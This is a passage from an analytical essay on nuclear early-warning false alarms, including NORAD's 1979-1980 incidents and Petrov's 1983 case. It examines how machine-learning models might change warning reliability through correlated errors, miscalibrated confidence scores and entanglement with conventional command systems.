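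His main argument was therefore about American strategy, and it would have given no reason to doubt the mass attack shown on NORAD's screens in 1979. It would also have misled him if the United States had really fired five missiles. His knowledge of the software presumably made it easier for him to trust this argument over a computer that reported high reliability.

*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) describes the worry that people cannot be sure an AI system is right when its reasoning is opaque. Petrov did not trace how his system had produced its warning either, but he knew that the system was new and unfinished. A user could know the same about a learned model.

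The popular claim that Petrov saved the world depends on what would have happened if he had confirmed the attack. In *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025), Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, says nobody would have launched on that information. Petrov was several levels below the leadership, and alerts went up the chain automatically. The leaders would first have issued a preliminary command, which only made it possible to transmit a launch order, and Podvig says they would have decided to fire only after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Blair disagreed, arguing that leaders who heard of an attack and had a couple of minutes to decide would have retaliated. Podvig's account is more convincing because it describes specific steps between the report and a launch, but nobody tested those procedures under a real warning of this kind, and tension that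 year was severe.

Petrov's case alone cannot show how reliable officers like him are. Someone inclined to distrust the computer will reject false warnings and may also reject a true one. No nuclear attack has ever tested whether officers would reject a true warning, and Petrov is famous because he turned out to be right. Measuring how readily people accept a machine's advice requires experiments with many participants.

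### What the Senate inquiry counted

Hart and his fellow senator Barry Goldwater counted the conferences that American command posts held to assess warnings.

| Conference | 1979 | January–June 1980 | What it meant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine missile display | 1,544 | 2,159 | Sensors had picked up something other than a threatening or ambiguous launch, or operators had changed a sensor's position or settings |
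| Missile display for a possible threat | 78 | 69 | Officers had to judge whether a detection threatened North America |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 | Senior officers joined, and commands began to protect their forces |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 | The president would have joined; none had ever taken place |

Most of the system's work was dismissing harmless signals, so the 3,703 routine conferences were not all false alarms of nuclear attack. The 147 conferences on possible threats, about two a week, come closer to what most people would call an alarm.

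Even the four threat assessment conferences had little in common. NORAD's computers caused the ones in November 1979 and on 3 June 1980. On 3 October 1979 a radar mistook a falling rocket body for a submarine-launched missile. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes how the Pentagon woke William Odom, an aide to the national security adviser, who wondered how to use the four or five minutes he thought remained. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four missiles from submarines in a training exercise, and the early path of one seemed to point towards the United States.

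### Why reliable parts do not give a known system rate

A simple formula shows what an engineer would need in order to calculate how often false warnings get past a system's checks. Let *r* be how often a source produces false data, and *m* the probability that every check misses it. The overall rate is the sum over all sources:

*r*₁*m*₁ + *r*₂*m*₂ + *r*₃*m*₃ + …

Repeated tests of parts can supply *r* for a worn-out chip, but not for a test scenario that gets into the live system, because that depends on how staff run tests and whether anyone pays for a separate computer. More reliable parts would not have prevented the false alarms of 1979 or 1983. The 1979 warning displays could have been working perfectly, since they showed the data they received, and the Soviet sensor of 1983 detected real infrared light.

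The value of *m* is no easier to find. The random numbers of June 1980 were suspicious on their own, but operators had to check the realistic scenario of 1979 against other sensors.

The terms also depend on each other. The broken chip mattered in 1980 because the test messages looked like attack warnings, no program compared the outgoing message with the original data, and Strategic Air Command's duty officer had orders to alert the bombers on any sign of attack. With a different message format, the chip might have needed only a repair. NORAD's system had 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions, far too many for anyone to list every such combination.

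### Normal accidents and high reliability

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will eventually have serious accidents even if competent people run them. These systems are interactively complex, meaning that small failures can combine in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot quickly understand. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that one step follows another so quickly or rigidly that people have little chance to intervene. Perrow called these accidents normal because they follow from the system's structure, not because they are frequent. Extra safeguards may not help, since they add more parts that can interact. A small example is the conference that sent an aircraft up after the June alarm was over.

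Scott Sagan applied the theory to nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). According to the National Security Archive's summary, he argued that the false alarms were symptoms of deeper faults in the command system's design, but that officials preferred to blame a cheap chip or a wrong tape. He thought the same alarms could have had more dangerous results during Soviet missile tests or a political crisis.

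High-reliability theorists, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that do dangerous work with few serious accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They attributed this record to backup equipment and people, leaders who put safety first, authority for staff on the spot to act, and constant training and learning from mistakes. NORAD's false alarms can also support this view. Backup data exposed the errors, and trained officers believed the sensors over the screens. Brown made this argument to Carter in 1979, and Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war.

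The fact that no accidental nuclear war has happened cannot settle the dispute, because Perrow's theory doesn't specify when the accident it predicts will occur. A better test is whether the organisation learned from its mistakes, and the evidence on that is mixed. NORAD launched no fighters in June 1980, and it did separate testing from live operations. But it got its test centre only after the accident that the centre could have prevented, and GAO found in 1985 that false events were still occurring.

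A separate test computer and a check on outgoing messages are ordinary precautions. If they would have prevented the alarms, then complexity did not make those alarms inevitable, and poor management explains much of what happened. Normal accident theory is more persuasive about the remaining faults, because NORAD could fix the cause of one alarm and still not know where the next would come from.

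### Diagnosis without a known rate

Investigators of past false alarms usually found where the false data had come from and could then change something specific, which is a fair argument for hard-wired systems. But they left some questions unanswered. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, reported after four months of work that his staff could not reproduce the exact 1979 failure and did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. Engineers blamed the 1980 alarms on one chip, but in July Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make the chip fail again. Forden and colleagues called their explanation of the 1983 alarm a guess, though the Soviet Union apparently added a satellite with a different viewing angle the next year, which fits that guess.

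Critics can claim with more confidence that nobody knew how often the whole system would fail. Before June 1980 NORAD kept no records of false data from its computers and communications equipment, and its spokesmen could only estimate that it occurred two or three times a year. Official lists disagreed even about the serious cases. GAO counted the 6 June alarm as a fifth threat assessment conference, while Brown's account lists it only as a lower-level conference. Even if the system had stayed the same, four threat assessment conferences in 18 months would be compatible with a long-run average of anywhere from about 0.7 to 7 a year. But NORAD brought new computers into use in 1979 and changed them again after each alarm. An organisation that now rejected a learned model because the model's failure rate was unknown would be applying a standard that NORAD's own system never met.

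## What changes when a learned model reads the warning data

Whether a learned model would improve on NORAD's rule-based system depends on which errors it would remove and which it would add. Those errors differ by task, and a model could perform at least four tasks in early warning.

| Task | What the model would do | Past cases with a known answer |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Separate possible missiles from sunlight, weather and faulty data | Plentiful, since sensors record harmless events every day |
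| Classification | Identify the type of missile and its likely path | Some, from missile tests, with simulations to fill gaps |
| Fusion | Combine satellite, radar and other data into one assessment | Many harmless events, but no nuclear attack |
| Forecasting | Estimate whether an adversary is about to attack | Almost none |

American work on such tools is partly public. Agahi (2026) reports in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that in 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to reduce false missile tracks. The Pentagon has since announced plans for software that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data. It is unclear how far the warning system already relies on learned models. At the *PONI Live Debate* (2025), held at CSIS, a Washington think tank,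 Sarah Mineiro of its Aerospace Security Project said that missile-warning analysis already used AI, but she was using a legal definition broad enough to cover much rule-based software.

### The case for a model

Supporters of using learned models first point to the amount of data. Nearly all of what satellites and radars pick up is harmless, and Agahi notes that analysts may not get through it quickly enough in a crisis.

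Their main technical argument is that a model could reduce missed attacks and false alarms at the same time. Adjusting a single heat threshold only trades one error for the other. A learned model can weigh many features together, such as how bright a signal is, how it moves and how it changes from second to second. Sunlight on a cloud may be as bright as a rocket but is unlikely to match it on every other feature. Programmers can also write rules that combine several features, but they have to foresee which combinations matter.

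A model could also look for odd patterns in sensor readings and warn operators that the equipment is faulty. This would be useful, although an ordinary software check would have caught NORAD's faulty chip in June 1980.

Faster analysis could also give people more time. Mineiro argued that an intercontinental missile's flight time is more or less fixed, so any time a machine saves in identifying missiles and plotting their paths is time for the president to think. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes similar reasoning among scholars who expect AI to be stabilising, and cites Cox and Williams's *The Unavoidable Technology* (2021) as an example. With more accurate warning, fewer false alarms would reach leaders, and earlier warning would give them longer to question the rest. Leaders who trusted the system to detect a real attack would also have less reason to act on an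 ambiguous signal.

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024), published by CNAS, where Scharre works, adds that better warning would strengthen deterrence, provided designers combine the speed of automation with human judgement. According to Shanahan, many experts who worry that AI will be destabilising also see benefits in using it for early warning.

A writer in War on the Rocks proposes a more specific use, in which an algorithm looks for evidence that an alert is false, giving leaders a reason to hold back. This is attractive for a state with submarines that can retaliate later, because a mistaken launch would be far worse than a late response. But the algorithm might also mistake a real attack for a false alarm, and a state that fears losing its whole arsenal in a first strike might not accept that risk.

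The evidence for these benefits is mostly indirect. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, pointed out that automation has improved safety in airliners and nuclear power plants, but they generally used "automation" to mean rule-based systems. They thought learned models were too immature to use in nuclear operations without human control. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, found both the optimistic and the pessimistic views plausible, with little evidence yet to decide between them.

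### What an alarm means

How seriously to take an alarm depends on how rare attacks are as well as on how good the sensor is. Bayes' rule combines the two. Let P(A) be the probability that a suspicious event is an attack, before any alarm, and P(H) the probability that it is harmless. P(S|A) is the probability that the sensor raises an alarm during an attack, and P(S|H) is the probability that it does so during a harmless event. Once the alarm sounds, the probability of an attack is

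P(A|S) = P(S|A)P(A) / [P(S|A)P(A) + P(S|H)P(H)].

Suppose that one suspicious event in a million is an attack, that the sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks, and that it raises a false alarm on one harmless event in 10,000. These numbers are invented. The rule gives

(0.99 × 0.000001) / (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.0001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.01.

An alarm from this apparently excellent sensor therefore means about a 1 per cent chance of attack. Among 100 million suspicious events, 100 would be attacks. The sensor would detect 99 of them, but it would also raise about 10,000 false alarms.

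| Alarm from | Attacks | Harmless events | Chance of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 99 | About 10,000 | About 1% |
| Two sensors with independent errors | 98 | About 1 | About 99% |
| Two sensors that share a tenth of their false alarms | 98 | About 1,000 | About 9% |

A second sensor with independent errors makes the warning convincing because it would repeat only about one of the first sensor's 10,000 false alarms. But if a tenth of those false alarms come from something that affects both sensors, the second would repeat about 1,000 of them. An alarm from the second sensor multiplies the estimated odds of an attack by nearly 10,000 if its errors are independent, but by only about ten if they are partly shared.

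Even a small overlap in the sensors' false alarms matters. If only one in a hundred false alarms is common to both sensors, the chance of an attack when both sound an alarm is about 50 per cent.

A model could improve every sensor and still make the whole system less trustworthy if it caused the sensors to give false alarms together. Suppose that an alarm from one of two sensors means a 1 per cent chance of attack, and alarms from both mean a 99 per cent chance. A model then cuts each sensor's false alarms by nine-tenths, but a tenth of those that remain occur on both sensors at once. An alarm from one sensor would now mean a 9 per cent chance of attack, but alarms from both would mean only about 50 per cent, because false alarms on both sensors would have become about a hundred times more common. Engineers who tested each sensor separately would see the improvement but miss the shared false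 alarms.

Testing could hardly reveal what fraction of one sensor's false alarms the other shares. By the 3/*n* rule, to show that the fraction was below one in a hundred, engineers would need about 300 false alarms from one sensor with no match on the other. At the invented rate, that would take three million suspicious events. NORAD held about 2,500 routine conferences a year in 1979 and 1980, and at that pace the test would last 1,200 years. As with the barriers in a warhead, engineers have to base the case for independence on how the parts work.

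The chance that an alarm signals a real attack also depends heavily on the starting probability. If one suspicious event in a thousand were an attack, as someone might believe in a severe crisis, a single alarm would mean about a 91 per cent chance of attack. Leaders base their starting estimate on intelligence and politics, and AI tools outside NC3 can influence that estimate.

### How a model can remove independence

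Software that handles both satellite and radar data can undo the advantage of having two physically different sensors. If one model combines the two streams and produces a single score, a fault in the model affects the whole assessment, and officers may no longer see that the sensors disagree. Separate models can make the same mistakes if developers train them on the same simulated attacks. Their errors also become linked if an alarm from the satellite model makes the radar model more likely to report a missile.

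Lin argues that an AI that combined data from all the warning sensors would almost certainly have taken the simulated attack of November 1979 for a real one. A realistic simulation supplies the data that sensors would produce in an attack, so recognising it as false requires someone to look beyond those data. Lin is right if the model received only the data stream contaminated by the simulation. But a model that also received data straight from the sensors might have noticed the mismatch, as officers did. Its designers would have had to keep the direct data separate and train the model to report such disagreements instead of averaging the conflicting data.

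The best experimental evidence that people working separately can make the same mistakes comes from ordinary software. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students at two American universities write programs from the same specification without discussing the work. The task came from an aerospace company. Each program had to decide from simulated radar reflections whether an object was a threat and, if so, signal the launch of an interceptor. After each program passed 200 tests, the researchers ran it on a million more.

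Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others passed more than 99 per cent of the tests. The published figures imply that if their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same test about 126 times. This actually happened 1,255 times, and in two of those tests eight programs failed together.

About half of the faults affected more than one program. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is correct in theory but can fail when a computer rounds its results. The group's most experienced programmer of real-time systems made several of the same mistakes as others. The shared faults the researchers analysed involved programs from both universities, so they were not only a matter of students at one university repeating one another's errors.

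Knight and Leveson were careful not to overextend this result, which came from one problem and programs of about 1,000 lines at most. They concluded that people who multiply the versions' failure rates may greatly overestimate the reliability of the combination, but they did not conclude that writing several versions was useless. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it.

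Two models trained on the same data would have more in common than these programmers, who shared only a specification. However, every program in the experiment received the same input, whereas a satellite model and a radar model would receive different inputs. The experiment is therefore a good reason to doubt a claim that two warning models err independently, but engineers cannot use it to estimate how many errors the models would share.

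Engineers could avoid some of the danger by training each sensor's model on different data, displaying each sensor's finding beside any combined score, and keeping one route from sensor to officer that bypasses the models. This would make fusion less convenient, since officers would again have to reconcile conflicting reports under pressure.

### Confidence scores

A learned model usually gives a score with its answer, such as a 99 per cent probability of attack. The score is calibrated if it matches the true frequency, so that 99 out of every 100 events with this score are attacks. A model can rank events well from least to most suspicious and still have badly calibrated scores.

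One common cause of miscalibrated scores is the mix of examples used in training. Because real attacks are rare, developers might train a model on equal numbers of simulated attacks and harmless events. Even if its scores were perfectly calibrated for that mix, they would be far too high in normal use. If one in every million suspicious events were an attack, a score of 99 per cent would correspond to a true probability of about one in 10,000. Engineers could correct the scores if they knew how common attacks are, but nobody does.

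They also need real outcomes to check the correction. Lin makes the general point that people can recognise a bad output only if they can compare it with the truth. Engineers can count how often a model gives a high score to a harmless event, but they have no real nuclear attacks with which to check how often it gives a low score to an attack, and simulated attacks are only a partial substitute.

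*Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) adds that even a well-founded average does not show whether a particular alarm is one of the rare mistakes. This is also true of rule-based systems, as the Soviet alarm of 1983 showed. With a learned model, officers may also be unable to find out why it gave a high score.

Horowitz and colleagues suggest that an alert should report a "flash" instead of a "launch". The sensor has detected only a flash, and officers who read "launch" may not realise that the software has already made a judgement for them.

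### Deliberate deception

An adversary could also try to cause errors deliberately. Horowitz and colleagues explain that false data can lead a neural network to give a wrong answer with high confidence, and that tampering with its training data can make it learn the wrong thing. When they wrote, developers could reduce the first weakness but not eliminate it. Amoroso and colleagues note that such attacks have exposed mistakes that a person would easily avoid.

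People tried to fool sensors long before machine learning, but a learned model could make it easier. An attacker might want to hide real missiles, and a third party might want to cause a false alarm. Either would find it hard to fool both a heat sensor and a radar, because the false heat and the false radar reflection would have to match in place and time. If one model interprets the data from both, deceiving that model might be enough. Secrecy prevents outsiders from judging how exposed any real warning system is.

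Deception also makes calculations based on a measured false-alarm rate unreliable. A rate of one in 10,000 describes ordinary conditions, but an adversary would look for the unusual conditions in which the model fails.

### Forecasting an attack

Predicting an attack before launch is the most ambitious use of AI in warning and the hardest to justify. A model that could do this would give hours or days of warning instead of minutes. It might look for patterns in the movement of missiles, submarines and aircraft, in communications, and in leaders' statements.

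The shortage of training data is even worse here than in detecting launches, because missile tests provide no examples of the weeks before a nuclear attack. Horowitz and colleagues also point out that preparations for a first strike can look like preparations to launch under attack. A state that sends its submarines to sea may be planning to strike or trying to protect them.

Intentions also differ from missiles because they may not have formed yet. A leader who has ordered military preparations may not have decided whether to use them. Agahi similarly distinguishes recognising a missile after launch from judging whether it is a threat, which is harder. Officers had to make that judgement during the Soviet exercise of March 1980.

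Experience would not necessarily improve the model's forecasts. If a state raised its alert level because the model predicted an attack, and no attack followed, nobody could be sure whether the forecast was wrong or the alert deterred the attack. The alert might also frighten the other side into preparing for war, which would appear to confirm the forecast. Developers would not have the clear test they have with weather forecasts, which do not affect the weather.

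A forecast might still be useful if it only prompted analysts to gather more information. It would be much more dangerous as a reason to raise nuclear alert levels, and most dangerous as a reason to strike first.

### Time gained and time taken away

Blair's timeline gives a rough limit on the time faster analysis could save after a launch. Satellites detect the missiles at minute 1 and warning teams report at minute 4, so even instant analysis would save only about three minutes at that step. Ground radars would still have to wait for the missiles to come into view, and officers would still have to reach and brief the president. Three extra minutes would be valuable to a president who has about seven, but only if the president can safely use them to think.

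Amoroso and colleagues call the expected gain an illusion because somebody has to check the model's answer. If the check takes three minutes, it uses up all the time the model saved. If it takes five, the president either loses two minutes or acts on an unchecked warning. But they have no measurements of how long a check would take, so they have shown only that the gain is uncertain. Whether the model saves time probably depends on the task. Officers can quickly compare a suggested missile path with radar data, but they may need far longer to work out why a model inferred hostile intent.

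Software can also shorten the time allowed for a decision, even when it works as intended. Amoroso and colleagues cite an example from conventional war, drawn from press investigations of Israeli targeting in Gaza that relied on unnamed sources. According to these reports, AI tools raised the number of potential targets from 50 a year to 100 a day, and one source spent about 20 seconds on each before approving a strike. If the reports are accurate, commanders used the machine's speed to demand more decisions, and the people checking its output had less time for each.

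A nuclear organisation could make a similar choice. If software produces an assessment three minutes earlier, planners can keep the existing deadline for a decision so that the president has longer, or set an earlier one so that missiles leave their silos sooner. Only the first option gives anyone more time to discover a mistake. A writer in War on the Rocks makes the same point about intelligence, since earlier signs of a strike could give commanders more time or help them pre-empt it more quickly.

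The incentive to move faster is strongest for a state that fears losing its weapons if it waits. The Arms Control Association's *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control* warns that convincing but wrong information matters most where states depend on launch on warning. Chatham House sees a large potential benefit if AI allows more time for decisions. Whether it does therefore depends partly on the nuclear policy a state chooses.

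### Where critics and supporters agree

The two sides of the CSIS debate were closer than its format suggested. Mineiro admitted that she had probably exaggerated her position for the occasion, and she excluded from it software that could release nuclear weapons without human supervision. Scharre, who argued against her, accepted the use of AI to design computer chips. Engineers can test a chip thousands of times before installing it, so they do not have to trust the model that helped design it.

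The same reasoning applies to predictive maintenance, because mechanics can inspect the part. Lin says it is entirely uncontroversial for nuclear staff to write reports in word processors with predictive text. He also thinks AI might help planners find good flight paths for cruise missiles before a conflict, when there is time to review the results. The stakes are higher in that case, but planners don't have to accept the model's first answer.

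Analysts agree less about using AI as its output gets closer to a decision. In their paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), Hruby and Miller see benefits in using AI for decision support and for more reliable communications. Scharre objects to AI tools used in nuclear decisions, as distinct from those used elsewhere in the nuclear enterprise.

Filtering is hard to place on either side of his line. On an ordinary day, a program that removes false tracks saves analysts tedious work, and they can review what it discarded. During an attack, the same program would determine which signals officers saw, and they might have no time to review the ones it discarded.

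## What it means for AI and nuclear command to be entangled

Scharre's distinction between AI in nuclear decisions and AI elsewhere is hard to apply because nuclear decisions rely partly on satellites, networks and intelligence reports that also serve conventional forces. Specialists call this overlap entanglement, and they were concerned about it before the current interest in military AI began.

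### Acton's argument

James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gave the best-known account of entanglement in *Escalation Through Entanglement* (2018). He argued that non-nuclear weapons could increasingly threaten the satellites, radars and communications links that nuclear and conventional forces share. A state might attack this equipment to win a conventional war, and its enemy might conclude that a nuclear attack was coming.

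*Why Is Nuclear Entanglement So Dangerous?* (Acton, 2019) uses American early-warning satellites as its main example. These satellites detect nuclear attacks but also trigger defences against non-nuclear missiles. In the paper's scenario, Russia fires non-nuclear missiles at targets in Europe and American interceptors shoot them down. Russia would then have a reason to attack the satellites even if it only wanted its non-nuclear missiles to get through. But losing the satellites would also make it harder for the United States to detect a nuclear launch, so Washington might see the attack as the start of a nuclear war.

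The United States has few such satellites. In *Command and Control in the Nuclear Posture Review*, Acton (2018) expected that once older satellites retired, the country would depend on six to detect a nuclear attack and four to communicate with nuclear forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes one current group of communications satellites, AEHF, as serving both nuclear and conventional forces.

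Acton describes three ways in which such an attack could lead to nuclear use. A state might fear losing its nuclear weapons and fire them while it still could. It might mistake a conventional attack for preparation for a nuclear one, which he calls misinterpreted warning. Or it might fear that it would soon lose the chance to destroy the enemy's nuclear weapons before they were launched, which he calls the damage-limitation window. In a later preface, Acton made clear that he did not think the United States could disarm Russia or China. The danger is that leaders might be reluctant to give up the option of trying, partly because they might not understand how badly it would work.

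A state can become more entangled without changing any of its own equipment. *For Better or For Worse* (Acton, 2019) describes such a case, though no war has tested its argument. If the United States deployed long-range, non-nuclear glide weapons, Russia's best means of detecting their launch would probably be its early-warning satellites. The satellites would then have a role in conventional war, giving the United States a reason to attack them.

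### What AI adds

With AI, entanglement means that nuclear decisions depend on systems, data or models that also serve other purposes, so that a fault, attack or change in one affects the other. In Acton's scenarios, the trouble starts when the target of an attack misreads the attacker's motive. With a learned model, it could start with a routine update that nobody in the nuclear organisation knows about. The dependence can take three forms.

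| Form | What nuclear and other users share | Example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared infrastructure | Satellites, radars, networks or computers | A satellite carries messages for nuclear and conventional forces | Map the equipment and its connections |
| Shared data or models | Training data, a trained model or its updates | One image model picks conventional targets and tracks nuclear missile launchers | Trace where each model and its data came from |
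| Influence on judgement alone | A conclusion that a person carries from one setting to another | An analyst reads a language model's summary and raises a threat estimate | Ask people what they read and what produced it |

Engineers can cut a network connection or train a separate model, but influence on leaders' judgement is much harder to remove, because intelligence analysts are supposed to have that influence.

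AI is directly integrated when it is used inside nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and indirectly integrated when it is used in other systems whose outputs reach nuclear decision-makers. A warning model that had its own computers and data and served only NC3 would be directly integrated with very little entanglement. Indirect integration nearly always involves entanglement, because those systems have other users too.

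Entanglement is also different from automated launch. A machine that fires missiles by itself could run on isolated equipment with no other purpose. In an entangled system, a president can keep full control of the launch decision and still base it on a mistake that a program made elsewhere.

Entanglement and cyber attack are distinct problems that overlap. An entangled system can fail by accident, without an attacker, and an intruder could break into a computer that serves only nuclear forces and so is not entangled. The problems overlap because shared systems give attackers more ways in. Acton adds that a state that discovered spies in a shared warning system might think they were about to disable it.

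### Peripheral systems and hidden influence

Much early writing on AI and nuclear weapons was about the effects of using AI in the weapons and their command systems. Avin and Amadae (2019), in *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons*, called these first-order effects. They were more interested in higher-order effects, which come from AI in systems further away, such as satellites that relay images and simulators that planners use to test strategies. They expected machine learning to spread faster in those systems because nuclear organisations were reluctant to use it in the core of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) and protected that core better.

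Avin and Amadae saw two problems with entangled systems. Organisations often do not regard these systems as nuclear, so they check their security less carefully. An attacker may make the same mistake and damage a system without realising that it has a nuclear role. Avin and Amadae admitted that it is not always easy to trace a path from a compromised peripheral system to an unauthorised launch. This is a fair objection to the more dramatic scenarios, but a weaker one to the possibility that a president could order a launch with full authority because of bad information.

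Michael Klare and Xiaodon Liang describe a danger in the other direction, from AI in one state's conventional forces to another state's nuclear forces. In the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024), they imagine planners using AI to choose targets early in a war. Human planners would normally check whether a strike might hit something the enemy needs for nuclear command. Software with poor code or incomplete data might give this risk too little weight and recommend the strike anyway. A program's mistake would then have caused the misinterpreted warning that Acton describes.

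Klare and Liang also wrote that China, Russia and the United States were installing AI in their nuclear command networks as well as their conventional ones. A year later Shanahan saw no evidence that any state intended to put AI directly into NC3 or its formal decision procedures, though he thought indirect integration was almost certain. They may disagree partly because "AI" can include old rule-based software, as it did in Mineiro's account of missile warning. The evidence for indirect integration is stronger because armed forces are much more open about their conventional systems.

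Shanahan worries most that leaders may not know that AI has shaped what they see. A staff officer might use a language model to help define a problem, and its wording could pass into a broader assessment and then into nuclear planning with no note of where it came from. The same could happen with the output of image models from Project Maven, an AI programme that the Pentagon set up in 2017. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. His account is a plausible inference from how staffs pass information upwards, but he gives no documented case of hidden influence on a nuclear decision. Such a case would be hard to document because the people involved would not know about the influence.

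### The American plan to connect sensors and commanders

The largest public programme that could increase entanglement is Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), the Pentagon's effort to connect sensors and commanders across all its forces. American armed services have traditionally built separate networks, so an Army unit might be unable to use data from an Air Force aircraft. GAO's *Defense Command and Control* traces JADC2's goals to 2019. In 2023 the Pentagon added "Combined" to the name, making it CJADC2, to emphasise data-sharing with allies. CJADC2 is a long-term approach covering many programmes, not a single machine or contract.

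The U.S. Department of Defense's *Summary of the Joint All-Domain Command & Control (JADC2) Strategy* (2022) divides command and control into three functions. "Sense" means collecting and combining data from land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. "Make sense" means analysing the data to understand events and predict what an adversary will do, using AI to speed this up. "Act" means making decisions and sending them to the forces.

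The fourth of the summary's five lines of effort is to integrate NC2 and NC3 with JADC2. The only explanation is a one-sentence promise to "collaborate and integrate" with nuclear command "where appropriate". Janes (2021) had reported that the specifics for nuclear forces would be in the classified version.

In March 2022, Admiral Charles Richard, then head of Strategic Command, told senators that the United States had never kept conventional and nuclear command fully separate and never would, C4ISRNET reported. He said that part of the JADC2 work was for nuclear command, and that conventional networks could give it extra routes and resilience. He added that some nuclear equipment would still have to meet a higher standard. But the extra routes would also carry conventional traffic, which gives an enemy a reason to attack them.

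Richard was talking mainly about communications, so his testimony is good evidence of shared infrastructure but does not show that conventional and nuclear staffs share learned models. The connection was still incomplete by 2024. Hays and Mineiro (2024) complained that NC3 had received less attention than the services were giving to their own parts of CJADC2.

CJADC2 is growing quickly on the conventional side. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026), the Pentagon planned to spend about $103 million on its main command software programme in fiscal 2025 and $240 million in 2026, and has requested more than $2 billion for 2027. Over $1.5 billion of that request would give more users access to the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines thousands of data streams and uses AI to process them. In March 2026 the Pentagon made Maven a programme of record,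 which gives it a more permanent place in the budget.

Budget officials still described the existing systems as "fragmented deployments", and GAO had recommended in 2025 that the Pentagon develop a framework to guide investment and measure progress. DefenseScoop's account of the 2027 request does not mention nuclear command. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) still lists NC3 integration as the fourth line of effort, but it relies on the 2022 strategy. The Pentagon has therefore stated this aim publicly, but outsiders cannot tell how far it has carried it out.

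### From a satellite photograph to a warning officer

AI could affect a nuclear warning without any connection between computers. In a hypothetical case, an image model analyzes satellite photographs of an adversary's bases during a tense week and flags several mobile missile launchers as leaving one of them. The detection is uncertain because clouds cover part of the base, and even if the launchers did leave, they may have left for an exercise.

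A language model then summarises the day's reports, writing that launchers have left the base but omitting the clouds and the exercises. An analyst reads both the original flag and the summary, mistakes them for two separate reports, and raises the estimated threat of an attack. Soon afterwards, an early-warning satellite detects an ambiguous flash. The warning officer, who has seen the new threat estimate but not the photographs, must then decide how seriously to take the flash.

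The sensor from the earlier Bayes example shows how much the starting estimate matters. Its alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 9,900, whatever they were beforehand. Suppose the image model's flag is ten times as likely to appear before an attack as before a harmless event. Counting the flag once justifies raising the starting odds tenfold, but counting it twice raises them a hundredfold.

| How the analyst treats the flag | Estimate before the alarm | Chance of attack after one alarm |
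|---|---|---|
| No flag | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1% |
| Counts it once | 1 in 100,000 | About 9% |
| Counts it twice | 1 in 10,000 | About 50% |

Nothing inside NC3 has changed. The satellite, its software and its false-alarm rate are the same in every row, and an engineer testing them would find no fault. Warning officers presumably do not do this arithmetic during an alarm, but they do consider whether an attack is plausible, and the higher estimate would affect that judgment.

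Analysts should still revise their estimates when evidence arrives, because a warning officer needs to know if launchers have left their base. In the example, the rise from 1 to 9 per cent is the correct response to the evidence, and only the rise from 9 to 50 per cent is a mistake. Analysts could count a report twice without AI, but language models might make this more common because they can quickly produce many summaries of one photograph that look like separate sources. An image model that missed real launchers would cause the opposite error, making officers too ready to dismiss a genuine attack.

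Independent sensors can still correct much of the error. If a radar that detects 99 per cent of attacks finds no missiles, the chance of an attack falls from 50 per cent back to about 1 per cent. In Blair's timeline, however, the radars may report only after the president has begun to deliberate. The analyst could have prevented the problem earlier by looking at the photograph or asking where the summary came from.

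Klare and Liang propose a firebreak, in which a person would have to carry information from the warning system to the separate system that authorises nuclear use. This would stop a faulty program from triggering a launch directly, but it would not help here because people already stand between the programs. The analyst and the warning officer each make their own decisions, and the error reaches the officer looking like an ordinary threat estimate.

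### How far the concept should extend

A definition of entanglement that counted every influence on a president would be too broad. Almost anything can influence a president, and Avin and Amadae even include the computer networks that bring news to the public and to civilian officials. Under that definition, all nuclear-armed states would be entangled with their newspapers and power companies, and the term would no longer help anyone decide which systems to examine. But a definition that required shared equipment would be too narrow, because it would exclude the satellite photograph case.

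A more useful test is whether someone can name the steps by which an AI error would reach a nuclear decision, and whether the error could plausibly change that decision before anyone caught it. Avin and Amadae use a similar idea from computer security when they ask which systems must work for authorised staff to detect a threat and respond, and for nobody else to be able to launch. Entanglement is then a matter of degree, and it is worse when one model is a single point of failure, which CNAS's *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025) treats as a major factor in the risk from AI.

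The same AI program can be entangled with nuclear command in one use and not in another. A weather model that uses machine learning might serve airlines, farmers and bomber crews. A bad forecast could delay a flight but would be unlikely to change a president's mind about whether an attack was under way. In 1983, sunlight on high clouds probably caused a false signal in the Soviet Union's warning system. If warning officers used the weather model to judge whether sunlight had caused a new signal, a wrong forecast could lead them to accept a false alarm or dismiss a real one.

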